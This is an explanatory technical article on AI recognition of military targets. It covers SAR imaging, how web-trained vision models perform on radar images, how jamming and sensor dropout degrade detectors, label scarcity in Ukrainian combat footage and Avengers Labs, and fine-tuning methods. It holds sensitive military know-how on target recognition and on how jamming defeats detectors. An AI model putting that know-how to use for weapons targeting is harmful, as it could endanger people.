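Brightness in a radar image shows how much of the pulse comes back. Calm water and smooth tarmac reflect the pulse away from the aircraft and look black. Two metal surfaces that meet at a right angle send it straight back, so a tank tends to appear as a cluster of bright dots beside a dark shadow.

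Radar images are also grainy because each pixel covers many small reflectors, such as blades of grass, whose echoes randomly reinforce or cancel one another. This grain is called speckle. In a perfectly uniform field, the share of pixels brighter than $k$ times the average is $e^{-k}$, so 14% are more than twice as bright as the average and 10% are less than a tenth as bright. More light reduces photon noise in a camera image, but a stronger radar pulse doesn't reduce speckle because it strengthens all the echoes equally. Averaging several images from different stretches of the flight path reduces speckle but makes the detail coarser.

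An airborne radar places objects in its image by their distance, which distorts their shape. The top of a mast is closer to the radar than its foot, so it appears shifted towards the radar, an effect called layover. If the radar looks down at an angle $\psi$ below the horizontal, a point at height $h$ shifts by $h\tan\psi$ and casts a shadow of length $h/\tan\psi$. At 45 degrees, a 10 m mast appears to lie flat across the 10 m of ground on the radar's side. At 15 degrees, a vehicle 2.3 m high casts a shadow 8.6 m long. The shadow always points away from the radar, whatever the time of day.

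Moving objects appear in the wrong place. The software works out an object's position along the flight path from the changing phase of the echo, and the object's own motion also changes the phase. The shift is $Rv/V$, where $R$ is the distance from the radar to the object, $v$ is the object's speed towards the radar and $V$ is the aircraft's speed. If a lorry is 10 km from an aircraft flying at 100 metres per second and approaches the radar at 5 metres per second, it appears 500 m away from its road. A model with good general knowledge about roads might wrongly conclude that the lorry is driving across a field.

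Viewing angle probably causes the most trouble for recognition. At a wavelength of 3 cm, a flat metal plate 1 m wide returns a strong echo only if it faces the radar to within about one degree. As a vehicle turns, its bright dots appear and vanish, so a T-72 seen from the front-left may look very different from the same T-72 seen from behind.

### Web-trained models on SAR images

In *On the Status of Foundation Models for SAR Imagery*, a US Air Force Research Laboratory study, Inkawhich (2025) tested web-trained vision models on synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images, using ten recognition tasks with military and civilian vehicles. Each model converted the images into vectors, and a simple program gave each test image the class of the training image with the nearest vector. Nine models that had never trained on SAR averaged between 26% and 34% accuracy. They included Meta's DINOv2 and DINOv3,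 which learn from images without captions. Size helped little, since the best model, with 6.7 billion parameters, scored only five points higher than a DINOv2 with 86 million.

Inkawhich then trained that small DINOv2 further on about 110,000 unlabelled SAR images, which raised its average to 61.6%. The next table shows results after fine-tuning with LoRA on five tasks with 40 vehicle classes each. The last column is for a model also trained on 68,000 unlabelled images from the collection used for these tests.

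| Difference between training and test images | DINOv2, no SAR training | DINOv2 with LoRA | SAR-trained, with LoRA | SAR-trained on the tests' collection too, with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 | 98.6 | 98.2 | 99.4 |
| Another radar frequency band | 30.5 | 95.2 | 94.0 | 97.6 |
| Steeper view | 11.5 | 45.6 | 44.1 | 63.8 |
| Other sides of the vehicle | 13.5 | 34.8 | 36.6 | 66.0 |
| More cluttered surroundings | 6.2 | 23.0 | 27.1 | 47.6 |

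Accuracy falls from 98.6% when vehicles appear at angles missing from the labelled images. In the fourth row, the labelled images showed vehicles from within a 60-degree arc and the test images covered the rest of the circle. Earlier training on general SAR images raised the score by less than two points. The model in the last column did much better, probably because its unlabelled images showed the same vehicles from every side. The images therefore contain the information needed to identify a vehicle, but a model can use it only if it has been trained on roughly the same view, and an army cannot easily arrange to image enemy vehicles from every side.

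Scores are lower still for civilian vehicles. *Cross-modal learning for SAR target recognition using optical vision foundation models* (Hirsch, Hopgood and colleagues, 2026) used heavily speckled images of ten types in Dayton, Ohio. DINOv3 with a newly trained final classifier got 26.9% right, and LoRA raised that to 29.8%. Label shift was part of the problem, since the training set had 364,291 sedans and only 353 articulated lorries, while the test set had 77 of each. Hirsch and colleagues also averaged DINOv3's vectors for ordinary aerial photographs of each class and trained the radar model to place its own vectors near that average, which raised the score to 33.3%. Counting sedans, SUVs, pickups and vans as one class raised it to 52.2%.

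Vision-language models also have to connect radar patterns with words. *SARVLM* (2025) tested OpenCLIP, an open replication of CLIP, on matching 5,000 SAR images with 5,000 captions. OpenCLIP's average success rate over the top one, five and ten matches was 0.49%, against about 0.1% for guessing. Training on SAR captions raised this to about 30%. On a set of ten military vehicle types, OpenCLIP's top five guesses included the right type 48.5% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected from picking five types at random. A simple classifier trained on the same model's image vectors told the ten types apart with 79.5% accuracy, so OpenCLIP's image encoder does register differences between the vehicles, but the model doesn't match those differences with the right names.

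In the question-answering tests in *SARLANG-1M* (Wei, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), nine models scored between 28% and 44% without tuning, although nearly half of the dataset's questions need only a yes or no. One model, LLaVA-1.5, mistook a group of storage tanks for "bright lights" in "a night scene", an understandable mistake for a model trained only on photographs, since the tanks appear as bright dots on black. Tuning with LoRA raised the scores of four models to between 69% and 73%. The paper describes this as comparable to human experts, but the comparison used only 30 questions. Three specialists averaged 58% and the best tuned model scored 63%, a lead of less than two questions.

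Newer models answer more accurately but can't locate objects. *XLSAR-Bench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses 405 complete scenes, averaging 7,153 pixels wide, that show ships, bridges, buildings and land use. GPT-6.1-sol answered 63% of the multiple-choice questions correctly and GLM-5.3-flash 67%. About half of the questions ask for the class of a single specified object, the easiest task, which raises both averages. If all seven kinds of question counted equally, both models would score a little under 50%. Human experts scored between 70% and 100% on each kind.

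When Jiang and colleagues asked models to draw a box around a described object, GPT-6.1-sol's box reached an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.5 in 10% of cases and GLM-5.3-flash's in 0.2%. LoRA fine-tuning raised another model's score on the questions from 34% to 75% but did not make its boxes more accurate. That model received shrunken copies of the scenes, in which a small ship may cover too few pixels to locate. Image size does not fully explain the difficulty. In *SARChat-Bench-2M* (2025), models locating objects from a description scored under 75% for one object and under 40% for several.

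In *FM4SAR-Bench 1.0*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the published results of 40 vision-language models and found that those built for SAR did not clearly beat those trained on mixed satellite and aerial data. They attributed this largely to the shortage of public, labelled SAR images.

### What jamming does to a model's input

An opponent can also degrade the input on purpose. Jamming includes several kinds of interference, which give a model quite different kinds of bad data.

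| What the opponent interferes with | What the model receives | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Video link | Frozen frames, smeared or missing blocks, or nothing | Missed objects, outdated positions |
| Satellite navigation | A clear picture with a missing or false position | Wrong context |
| Radar | Extra noise, or echoes from objects that don't exist | Missed objects, false objects |
| Camera | An area of glare, with the rest of the picture often darker | Missed objects in and around the glare |

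Losing packets from a compressed video can damage later frames too, because most frames contain only the changes since an earlier frame. Suppose each frame travels in 10 packets, 1% of packets go missing at random, and nothing replaces them. A single frame has a $0.99^{10}$, or about 90%, chance of arriving intact. The thirtieth frame in a chain also needs the 29 frames before it, so its chance is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. *Lost in Transmission* (2022) found that tracking programs did worse as packet loss increased, because the visual errors destroyed information about an object's place and shape over several frames, and that the effect was greater in longer videos.

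Compression by itself can be fairly harmless if the software preserves the information that matters. *Towards Live Video Analytics with On-Drone Deeper-yet-Compatible Compression* (2021) reports that drone video could be compressed considerably more with little or no loss in vehicle detection. In *Adaptive Data Transport Mechanism for UAV Surveillance Missions in Lossy Environments* (2024), a drone sent only half of its frames, and choosing them with a trained network instead of at random improved a combined score for detection and tracking by about 45%.

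False navigation data leaves the picture untouched. Say that a vehicle is too blurred to classify, so the image alone gives even odds of military or civilian, and the system falls back on a map. In one district, 90% of vehicles are military, and in the next, 10%. If a false satellite signal moves the drone across the boundary, the estimate drops from 90% to 10% with no change in any pixel. The reasoning is correct, but the position it starts from is false. SAR is sensitive to position in another way too. With a 3 cm wavelength, an error of 7.5 mm in the aircraft's recorded path shifts an echo by half a cycle, which is enough to make echoes cancel where they should add up. (Motion sensors and focusing software can usually cover the few seconds that an image takes.)

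*A Comprehensive Survey of Machine Learning Applied to Radar Signal Processing* (2020) distinguishes blanket jamming, which drowns echoes in noise, from deception, which includes creating multiple false objects. If a jammer adds nine times the radar's own noise power, the signal-to-noise ratio falls to a tenth, and weak echoes disappear. False echoes are a worse problem because a detector can work as designed and still report them with high confidence. The survey cites a neural network that sorted signals into four groups, including both kinds of jamming, with 99.86% accuracy. But recognising the jamming doesn't recover the scene behind it, and few published figures seem to exist for how much jamming lowers the scores of detectors or vision-language models on radar images.

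A laser or searchlight pointed at a camera saturates some pixels, erasing the detail they would have recorded. Light scattered inside the lens washes out the area around them. Automatic exposure may then darken the rest of the picture, much as a burning car makes a man fade from a thermal image.

### Recognition on board and an opponent who adapts

Some Ukrainian drones run their own recognition software, which avoids the damage from link jamming because it receives the frames before any radio transmission. The drone can then send its findings as short messages. In *Semantics First, Pixels Later* (2026), a language model answered questions from such messages with 73.9% accuracy when all of them arrived and 72.2% when 40% of the packets were lost. A simpler rule-based reader, averaged over 200 simulated runs, fell from 75.6% to 69.0%. The language model scored over 44.6% from the questions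 alone, which makes its result less impressive. The test also removed packets independently, but a jammer can block a link for minutes.

On-board recognition doesn't help against dazzle, false echoes or a false position, because these corrupt the data before the software receives it. If the link to the operator is also down, no one can check the result.

The error bound of Ben-David and colleagues treats the conditions of use as given, but in war the opponent partly chooses them. Imagine a radar detector that scores 80% under noise, 75% under false echoes and 40% when the two alternate. Its average is 65%, but an opponent who has found the weak spot will hold it to 40%. The relevant figure is therefore

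$$\min_{j \in J} A(h, j)$$

where $A(h,j)$ is the accuracy of model $h$ under interference $j$, and $J$ is everything the opponent can do. If the developers retrain on alternating interference, the opponent looks for the next weak spot, and the new training data is out of date.

*A Unified Anti-Jamming Design in Complex Environments Based on Cross-Modal Fusion* (2025) simulates part of this contest between radar and jammer. The jammer switches between three kinds of interference, in a fixed order or at random, and a trained network chooses the radar's waveform in response. The paper reports that this suppressed the interference, but a real opponent could use a kind outside those three.

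### Combining sensors

Using several sensors makes the opponent's job harder, since smoke that blinds a camera may barely affect long-wave thermal radiation. Early fusion stacks the images from all the sensors and feeds them to one network. Late fusion runs a separate detector on each sensor and merges the results. Many detectors do something in between, with one encoder per sensor, and combine the encoders' features, for instance as a weighted sum:

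$$F = w_v F_v + w_t F_t + w_r F_r$$

The features $F_v$, $F_t$ and $F_r$ come from the RGB, thermal and radar images, and the network can recalculate the weights for each part of the scene. This requires aligned images, which is difficult with SAR because layover shifts the top of a mast by metres.

Bayes' theorem gives the possible gain from sensor fusion. Suppose an object is equally likely to be a person or a rock. The RGB image is three times as likely if the object is a person, and the thermal image is four times as likely. Separately, the images give a 75% and an 80% probability that the object is a person. If the sensors' errors are independent, the combined odds are 12 to 1, or 92%. If the same dust cloud disturbs both sensors, their errors are not independent and 92% is too high.

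Combining visible-light and infrared images can improve detection only slightly. *Admoab-DETR* (2026) lists results for road scenes from the FLIR dataset, where one version of its detector had an mAP of 50.7 with both images, 49.5 with infrared alone and 39.3 with visible light alone. Adding the visible-light camera to the infrared one gained only 1.2 points, so its main value there would be as a backup.

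### When one input is missing

A fusion detector can lose far more accuracy when a sensor fails than it gained from having that sensor. *Residual Optimal Transport-Based Experts Collaboration Towards Modality-Aware Infrared-Visible Object Detection* (2026) removed one of the two images from a growing share of image pairs during testing. The table gives the mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 for one of the detectors compared, on FLIR roads and LLVIP streets.

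| Share of pairs with one image missing | FLIR | LLVIP |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 78.7 | 97.5 |
| 20% | 67.6 | 86.8 |
| 50% | 55.3 | 75.8 |
| 80% | 43.0 | 59.6 |
| 100% | 35.0 | 51.7 |

The paper's own detector, FlexibleFusion, was designed for missing inputs and still scored 76.0 on FLIR and 95.6 on LLVIP when every pair was missing one image. The remaining images therefore contained most of the information needed for detection. The other detector lost over half of its score on FLIR mainly because it had come to depend on having both images.

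The usual remedy is to remove sensors at random during training. If a proportion $p$ of pairs lose one image, with equal chances for each, the training objective becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-p)\,\ell_{\text{both}} + \frac{p}{2}\,\ell_{\text{visible}} + \frac{p}{2}\,\ell_{\text{infrared}}$$

where each $\ell$ is the detector's average error with those inputs. The network now has to work with either image alone. The cost is that it sees fewer images and fewer complete pairs. At $p = 0.6$, according to *On Modality Incomplete Infrared-Visible Object Detection* (2025), up to 30% of the images go unused. The paper's answer is to split a pair into two separate training examples instead of throwing one image away. *Admoab-DETR* got its best balance at 0.6 and found that much higher rates left the part of the network that combines the two images undertrained.

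Another approach, used in *ModalPatch* (2026), is to predict a missing sensor's features from earlier frames. Added to several 3D detectors, it raised mAP by an average of 4.7 points when inputs dropped out 10% of the time and 11.1 points at 30%. The method suits brief dropouts. During a long one, the earlier frames become outdated, and the prediction may still include a vehicle that has since driven away.

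These tests are easier than battlefield conditions because the detector is trained for the rate of missing images it meets. *Towards Robust Optical-SAR Object Detection under Missing Modalities* (2025), like earlier work, uses the same missing rate for training and testing, but losses from jamming would not match the training rate. Software can also easily detect a missing image and set that sensor's weight to zero, whereas a frozen frame or a false echo looks like valid data. In the example of the person and the rock, a thermal feed that froze while a person stood there would keep adding its 4-to-1 evidence for a person after the person had left. *RTFDNet* (2026) tests corrupted and unstable signals as well as missing ones, which is closer to what a jammed sensor delivers.

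## Combat recordings and the shortage of labels

A detector can learn to cope with snow, frozen video or an unfamiliar camera if it trains on recordings of those conditions in which someone has labeled the objects. Drones over Ukraine have filmed millions of hours of video, but far less of it has been labeled.

### Why labelled combat images are rare

Armies keep their recordings secret because a video of a strike also shows where the drone was and how much its camera can make out. Ukraine's defence ministry runs Avengers, a system that collects video from drones and CCTV and finds Russian equipment in it. The ministry declined to give Reuters information about the system in 2024, according to *Ukraine collects vast war data trove to train AI models*, a Reuters report reprinted by AsiaOne.

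Labels are also scarce because checking what a sensor recorded at the front is dangerous. On a test range, someone can walk over to a grey blob and see what it is, but nobody at the front will do that for the sake of a label, so the object's identity often stays unknown.

Labels also lose value when the sensor changes. The two-camera comparison by Lenhard and colleagues showed that a detector trained on one thermal camera can do much worse on another's images. An army that buys new cameras may therefore have to label some of the footage they record.

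Rare vehicles are a problem even in a very large archive. Suppose a certain jamming vehicle appears in one of every 10,000 frames. An archive of 5 million frames then has 500 pictures of it, which sounds workable, but if they come from five clips of 100 frames each, most of them are near-copies. Statisticians correct for this with the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

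where $n$ is the number of frames, $m$ the number of frames per clip and $\rho$ the correlation between frames of the same clip. With $\rho = 0.5$, the 500 frames are worth about ten unrelated pictures. (The formula applies to averages and is only a rough guide for training.)

Drawing boxes by hand on 5 million frames, at one minute per frame, takes about 83,000 hours, or 46 years of full-time work for one person. Software can carry a box from one frame to the next, which saves most of that time but also copies any mistake into every frame that follows.

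The annotator may also not know what the object is. By Johnson's original criteria, an observer has about a 13% chance of identifying the type of a vehicle 7 pixels high, and an annotator has only the same 7 pixels. Asking three people and taking the majority answer helps a little. If each is right 70% of the time, independently, the majority is right 78% of the time. But people who look at the same misleading blob tend to make the same mistake. A better method is to run the video forward to when the drone was close, identify the vehicle there, and copy the label back to the blurred frames. This gives reliable labels for poor images, though only for objects that a drone later approached.

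### What wrong labels do

Take a simple case in which every picture shows either a tank or a lorry, and each label is wrong with probability $\eta$, at random. The chance that the label on picture $x$ reads "tank" is then

$$\tilde{P}(\text{tank} \mid x) = \eta + (1-2\eta)\,P(\text{tank} \mid x)$$

If 20% of labels are wrong, 80% of tank pictures and 20% of lorry pictures are labelled "tank". A model with enough examples can still learn the right rule, because "tank" is still the more common label for tanks. But the gap between the two rates is 60 points, down from 100 with perfect labels, so the model needs roughly $1/0.6^2$, or 2.8, times as many labels to learn the rule equally well.

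Labelling errors in front-line footage are unlikely to be random. An annotator who expects tanks will mistake a blurred lorry for a tank more often than a blurred tank for a lorry. More labels of this kind don't help, because the model learns the annotator's bias.

Wrong labels in the test set distort the score as well. If a share $e$ of the test labels is wrong and the model's own errors are independent of them, a model with true accuracy $a$ gets a measured accuracy of

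$$m = e + a(1-2e)$$

If 10% of the labels are wrong, a perfect model scores 90% and a model that is right 90% of the time scores 82%. A model that has learned the annotators' mistakes can score 100% while being right only 90% of the time, so a very high score on blurred images may be a bad sign.

In detection, annotators can also miss objects entirely. Suppose a set of frames shows 100 people and the annotators mark 80. A detector finds 90 people, 75 of them marked, and reports nothing else. Its true recall is 90% and its precision 100%. Measured against the labels, its recall is 94% and its precision 83%, because each of the 15 unmarked people it found counts as a false alarm. Unmarked people do more harm in training, because the detector learns to treat such shapes as background.

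### Avengers Labs

Ukraine has built a training platform on its combat recordings. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence described Avengers Labs in August 2026 as an annotated dataset of 5 million battlefield frames, in *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. Most come from DELTA, the Ukrainian forces' battle-management system, and the ministry keeps adding more. The frames show tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry and aerial targets such as Shahed attack drones. According to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology*, thousands of daylight cameras and infrared sensors supply the data. Neither government has published how the frames divide between day and night, visible light and thermal, or tanks and infantry.

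Companies can't take the data away. The platform is encrypted and runs on cloud servers outside Ukraine, where companies train their models without viewing the videos, according to Slovo i Dilo's *Украина открывает союзникам доступ к более 5 млн видео с поля боя* (2026), which draws on a New York Times article. They pay nothing but must give the Ukrainian army licences for the software they develop. Keeping the videos hidden protects secrets, but a company that cannot look at the frames presumably cannot check the labels either, or see what kinds of images its model gets wrong. It depends on the ministry's annotators for both training and testing.

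More than 30 Ukrainian companies train models on the platform, and three of the resulting products are in use at the front, according to ministry figures reported in LB.ua's *Британські оборонні компанії отримають доступ до української ШІ-платформи Avengers Labs* (2026).

Britain was the first foreign country to get access. On 24 August 2026 President Volodymyr Zelenskyy and Prime Minister Andy Burnham signed the UK government's *Joint Declaration of Intent*. The declaration creates no legal obligations and does not mention Avengers Labs, but a British press release of the same day promises access. *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that a month later Britain's defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses, above all for drones that have lost their radio link or satellite navigation. The companies receive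 anonymised data after a delay, so that it doesn't endanger soldiers who are still fighting. *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026) mentions a similar April agreement with Germany on data from DELTA and other systems. Denmark joined the platform in November.

### Five million frames, not videos

Several news reports put the archive at 5 million videos, which would be far more footage than 5 million frames. Five million frames played at 25 per second last 56 hours, while 5 million one-minute videos would last about 83,000 hours.

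The figure of 5 million refers to frames, not videos. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence said "frames" in August, and Interfax-Ukraine quotes the Ukrainian text, which has "кадрів" ("frames"). The ministry's *Ukraine and Denmark launch strategic cooperation in defence AI* (2026), published on 18 November, days after the reports of 5 million videos, still gives the number as 5 million frames. This also fits a statement from March, when the defence minister at the time, Mykhailo Fedorov, spoke of millions of annotated images from tens of thousands of combat flights, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine opens its battlefield data to allies to train AI models*. With 50,000 flights, 5 million would be 100 per flight, a plausible number of frames but not of separate videos.

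The mix-up may come from the word "кадри", which can mean either frames or footage in general. Fakti.bg's *Ukraine Provides Its Allies with 5 Million Military Videos* refers to videos in its headline but frames in its first sentence. The 5 million are annotated frames, though the platform may well store raw video too. UNIAN, a Ukrainian news agency that also relays the New York Times article, describes a good deal of unprocessed footage alongside thousands of labelled videos.

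A second mix-up concerns the hours of footage. *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab* (Ritters, 2026) describes a portal that opened in March with direct access to over two million hours of footage, "the equivalent of 228 years". Reuters gave those figures in 2024 for OCHI, a separate non-profit system, and the ministry's platform does not offer direct access. Brave1 Dataroom is another separate platform, built on software from the American company Palantir. Its first datasets were visual and thermal images of aerial targets, according to *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*, published by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence.

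### Three performance claims

The ministry says that a detection system trained on the dataset finds 70% of all enemy targets in real time. This is a claim about recall, which can only be measured against a count of all the targets present, and nobody has that count at the front. The figure was probably measured against the targets that human analysts found in the same video. If the filmed area contained 100 vehicles, and the analysts saw 60 and the system found 42 of those, the system detected 70% of the vehicles the analysts saw but only 42% of those present.

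It also matters whether the 70% applies to each frame or to each object over a whole video. If frames were independent, a detector with a 70% chance of finding an object in any one frame would find it at least once in five frames 99.8% of the time. Frames from the same clip are not independent, so the real figure would be lower. If the 70% already accounts for all the frames, the system misses three in ten objects however long the drone films them.

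The ministry gives no false-alarm rate. Without one, the 70% figure could describe an excellent system or a useless one, since a detector that puts boxes everywhere finds nearly everything. The ministry says the system works by day and by night, but it does not break the figure down by distance, weather or type of object, and it names no outside evaluator. The figure is more relevant than a laboratory score because it comes from a system in daily use, but there is no way to tell how hard the cases were.

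The second claim, that the system processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month, measures workload. That is about 3,300 streams a day, so the software runs at scale. At that volume, the missing false-alarm rate matters. If streams averaged 30 minutes and produced one false alarm every ten minutes (both invented figures), operators would have to dismiss about 10,000 false alarms a day. The ministry's older claim, that Avengers spotted 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week, has a similar weakness, because a tank filmed by six drones might count six times.

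The third claim comes from the head of a company that used the platform to develop a combat model. He told the New York Times that training statistics showed an error rate below 5%. Other outlets' reports on the article differ on what counted as an error. Slovo i Dilo refers to false positives. UNIAN uses a phrase meaning false activations, but says just before it that these include missed targets.

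The choice of definition greatly changes the result. For example, a drone's detector might process 10,000 frames, 100 of which show a tank, and find the tank in 70 of those.

| Meaning of "5% errors" | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real tanks |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of the alarms are false | about 4 | 95% |
| 5% of the frames without a tank cause an alarm | 495 | 12% |

If the company's error rate includes missed targets, its model finds over 95% of the objects in its test, far more than the 70% that the ministry reports for its own system. The company's test may have been easier, for example with only one kind of vehicle at short range. Frames from the same flight may also have ended up in both the training set and the test set, so that the model was tested on near-copies of its training images. The test labels contain errors too, and if more than 5% of them are wrong, a measured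 error below 5% means that the model reproduces some of the annotators' mistakes. No outsider appears to have checked the company's figure, and it is weak evidence of how the model performs on a drone.

### Enabled Intelligence and STORE

Zavadska (2026) reports in *Half a Million Hours of Ukraine Drone Footage Added to AI Dataset* that the data-labelling company Enabled Intelligence added 500,000 hours of Ukrainian drone footage to its library in June 2026. The company offers the footage for training in target recognition and intelligence gathering. STORE, the European dataset on which Liezenga and colleagues tested detectors, is much smaller.

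| | Avengers Labs | Enabled Intelligence | STORE (the part tested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | About 5 million annotated frames | Over 500,000 hours of video | 3,316 frames from 80 videos, with 10,683 marked people and vehicles |
| Origin | The war in Ukraine | The war in Ukraine | Military sites in France and Norway |
| Access | Approved companies, inside the platform | Approved users in the US, Ukraine and NATO countries | Not public |

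The first two sizes measure different things. At 25 frames per second, 500,000 hours of video contain 45 billion frames, 9,000 times as many as Avengers Labs has. Labelling one frame per second by hand, at a minute per frame, would take about 17,000 person-years of full-time work, so careful hand labels can cover only a small part of the footage. The unlabelled footage may still be useful, since Inkawhich's gains from unlabelled radar images suggest that a model can learn a lot about a sensor before anyone labels anything.

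Enabled Intelligence does not disclose who supplied its footage, according to RBC-Ukraine. A developer could therefore train a model on one archive and unknowingly test it on the same flights in another.

STORE is far smaller, but its recordings were easier to label well. A project that films on a military site can keep a list of the vehicles present and where they stood, so annotators don't have to guess what an indistinct shape is. The tests on STORE don't make clear whether its team worked from such a list. But nobody on a recording site is hiding to survive, and a few vehicles on two sites offer far less variety than a front line hundreds of kilometres long. Staged recordings are therefore better for measuring a detector's accuracy at a known distance, while combat recordings are better for training it.

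### What a huge archive leaves out

Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's new AI platform trains weapons on five million frames* describes Avengers Labs as a dataset of Russian military targets. That serves Ukraine's purpose, but a foreign buyer has to consider how much the data would help against another army. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, warned in the New York Times article that the data may work less well in conflicts with other weapons and vehicles. Training on thousands of T-72s among Ukrainian treelines gives a model no examples of a Chinese tank in a rice field, or of any vehicle in a desert, where the ground at noon may be hotter than an engine.

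Some of the British pilot projects have even less to do with the drone images. One uses Ukrainian data and British technology to turn buried fibre-optic cable into a sensor for protecting military bases.

The archive has gaps even for Ukraine's own use, because it contains only what drones filmed, and drones fly where commanders expect to find something. Crews keep the camera on a vehicle they spot and fly closer, but leave empty fields quickly. The frames therefore probably show more vehicles, closer and nearer the centre of the picture, than a drone would record when searching an area by itself.

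The worst gap in the labels is the vehicles that annotators overlook. If 40 vehicles in the filmed fields are under good camouflage nets and the annotators notice ten, the other 30 go into the training set as background. The model then has three times as many examples teaching it to ignore vehicles under nets as examples teaching it to find them. The test set has the same omissions, so the score doesn't reveal the problem. More footage with labels from the same source wouldn't change the proportion. Only outside information can correct it, such as seeing a vehicle drive out from under its net an hour later.

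Operators' choices introduce a related bias, as they do in published strike clips, because an object that an operator examined and spared may leave no record, or none with a label. The ministry's list of what the frames show includes only targets and doesn't mention civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. According to UNIAN, a category such as "tanks" on the platform's menu becomes an option on the weapon's menu, which a soldier selects before launching the drone. A detector with no class for tractors must either ignore a tractor or assign it to one of its existing classes.

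### How fast models age

Both armies keep altering their vehicles' appearance with welded cages, nets and cut branches, and each change makes older training images less representative. There seems to be no published measurement of how quickly this lowers a detector's accuracy. The closest figure comes from C-UAS Hub's *UK and Ukraine strike three year drone technology pact*, which says that drone designs in Ukraine reportedly evolve every six weeks. Aerial targets may change shape that often, but a new motor or radio needn't change a drone's appearance, and tanks change more slowly.

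Anecdotal evidence suggests that opponents also adapt to the software. UNIAN mentions a Russian method of countering Ukrainian drones that use AI, and quotes an expert who thinks such tricks may work until the systems learn, though he does not say how long that would take.

Retraining is just as poorly documented. Portfolio's *Megkeseríti az oroszok életét Ukrajna új játékszere* (2024) reported that Ukraine's defence ministry continually improved the Avengers model with new data, including for partly covered vehicles, and the ministry now describes the dataset as continuously updated. But new data in an archive does not reach a drone until someone retrains the model and installs it. If the data arrives after a delay $d$, installation takes a time $i$ and retraining happens at intervals of $r$, the newest data in a working model is on average

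$$\text{age} = d + i + \frac{r}{2}$$

old. With a delay of four weeks, two weeks for installation and a new model every twelve weeks, the average is 12 weeks, and just before each update it is 18. If designs really changed every six weeks, the model would usually be two generations behind. (The delay for British companies is real, but its length is not public, and the other times are invented.)

Ukraine could measure the ageing by training a detector on frames up to the end of March, for example, and testing it separately on frames from April, May and June. Splitting the frames by date would also stop near-copies from the same flight from inflating the score. To separate ageing from a change in the weather, Ukraine would need to train a second detector on recent frames and run the same tests on it.

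Even frequent retraining is limited by the shortage of labels. When a new kind of armour first appears, only a handful of frames show it, and annotators may not recognise it. The archive accumulates thousands of good examples only after the armour has been in use for some time.

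## Fine-tuning on few examples

A handful of labelled frames showing a new kind of armoured vehicle is too few to train a detector from scratch, so developers adjust a model that already distinguishes vehicles in other images. How much of the model they should change depends on how many labels they have and how much the new images differ from those the model was trained on.

### How much of the model to change

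The smallest change is a new classifier. The pretrained encoder stays frozen, meaning that its weights don't change, and converts each image into a vector $z$. Training sets only the matrix $C$ and the offsets $c$ in

$$p = \text{softmax}(Cz + c)$$

where softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With 1,000 numbers in $z$ and 18 vehicle classes, that makes 18,018 trained values, and a few dozen pictures per class may be enough to set them. But the classifier can use a difference between two vehicles only if the encoder's vectors register it. When Medeiros and colleagues tuned only the final layers of YOLO-World, they closed 80% of the gap on thermal images of pedestrians and just 29% on depth images.

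LoRA changes more. A network consists largely of matrices of weights, each of which multiplies a vector of inputs. LoRA freezes such a matrix $W$ and adds the product of two thin ones:

$$W' = W + BA$$

For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix $W$ and a rank of 16, $A$ has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, and $B$ has 4,096 rows and 16 columns. Together they have 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 trained values, or 0.8% of the 16.8 million in $W$. $A$ maps the 4,096 inputs to 16 numbers, and $B$ maps these to the 4,096 outputs. $B$ usually starts at zero, so the addition does not change the model's behavior before training. After training, developers can add $BA$ to $W$ permanently, which does not slow the model, or keep $A$ and $B$ in a small separate file. A unit with three kinds of thermal camera could store one large model and a small file for each kind.

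Full fine-tuning changes every weight. It can adapt a model to images less like its training data, but it needs far more memory than methods that train fewer values. By a common rule of thumb, training takes 16 bytes per trained value, so a model with 7 billion weights needs about 112 gigabytes, more than an 80-gigabyte graphics processor holds. A few hundred examples also can't determine billions of values, so the model may fit them by relying on incidental features, such as the brightness of the ground on the day the images were taken.

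All three methods normally need labels or captions from the target domain. Distillation takes the answers from another model instead. An ordinary camera and a thermal camera, mounted side by side, record the same scene at the same moment. A detector trained on photographs, the "teacher", processes the colour picture, while a "student" processes the thermal one and learns to give the same output. Because the two pictures line up, the teacher's box around a truck also fits the truck in the thermal image. One part of the training typically minimises

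$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

where $p_k$ is the teacher's probability for class $k$ and $q_k$ the student's. If the teacher gives 90% to "truck" and 10% to "car" and the student gives 60% and 40%, the sum is 0.23. It is zero when the two agree.

This method is weak at night, when a thermal camera is most useful, because the teacher's visible-light image is black. If the teacher misses a man, the student is trained to treat his warm figure as background. Using image pairs taken in daytime avoids this, but a vehicle may look quite different in thermal images at noon and at midnight.

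### T-CLIP and the search for the right caption

Without extra training, CLIP ranks the correct caption first for 0.3% of thermal images in a test with 2,252 images and captions from KAIST, a dataset of street scenes by day and night. Random guessing would be right for 0.04%. *T-CLIP* used Qwen2.5-VL to write two captions for each image, one about the scene and one about heat. It then trained a separate LoRA on each kind of caption and, at test time, combined the two outputs with weights of 80% and 20%. Training took about an hour and a half on one GPU.

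| Method | What training changes | Right caption first | Right caption in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Nothing | 0.3% | 3.4% |
| CLIP-Adapter | A small module after the frozen encoder | 1.8% | 12.3% |
| DeCLIP | All weights | 3.8% | 20.6% |
| One LoRA, scene captions | Added matrices | 7.0% | 33.2% |
| Two LoRAs, scene and heat captions | Added matrices | 7.8% | 37.4% |

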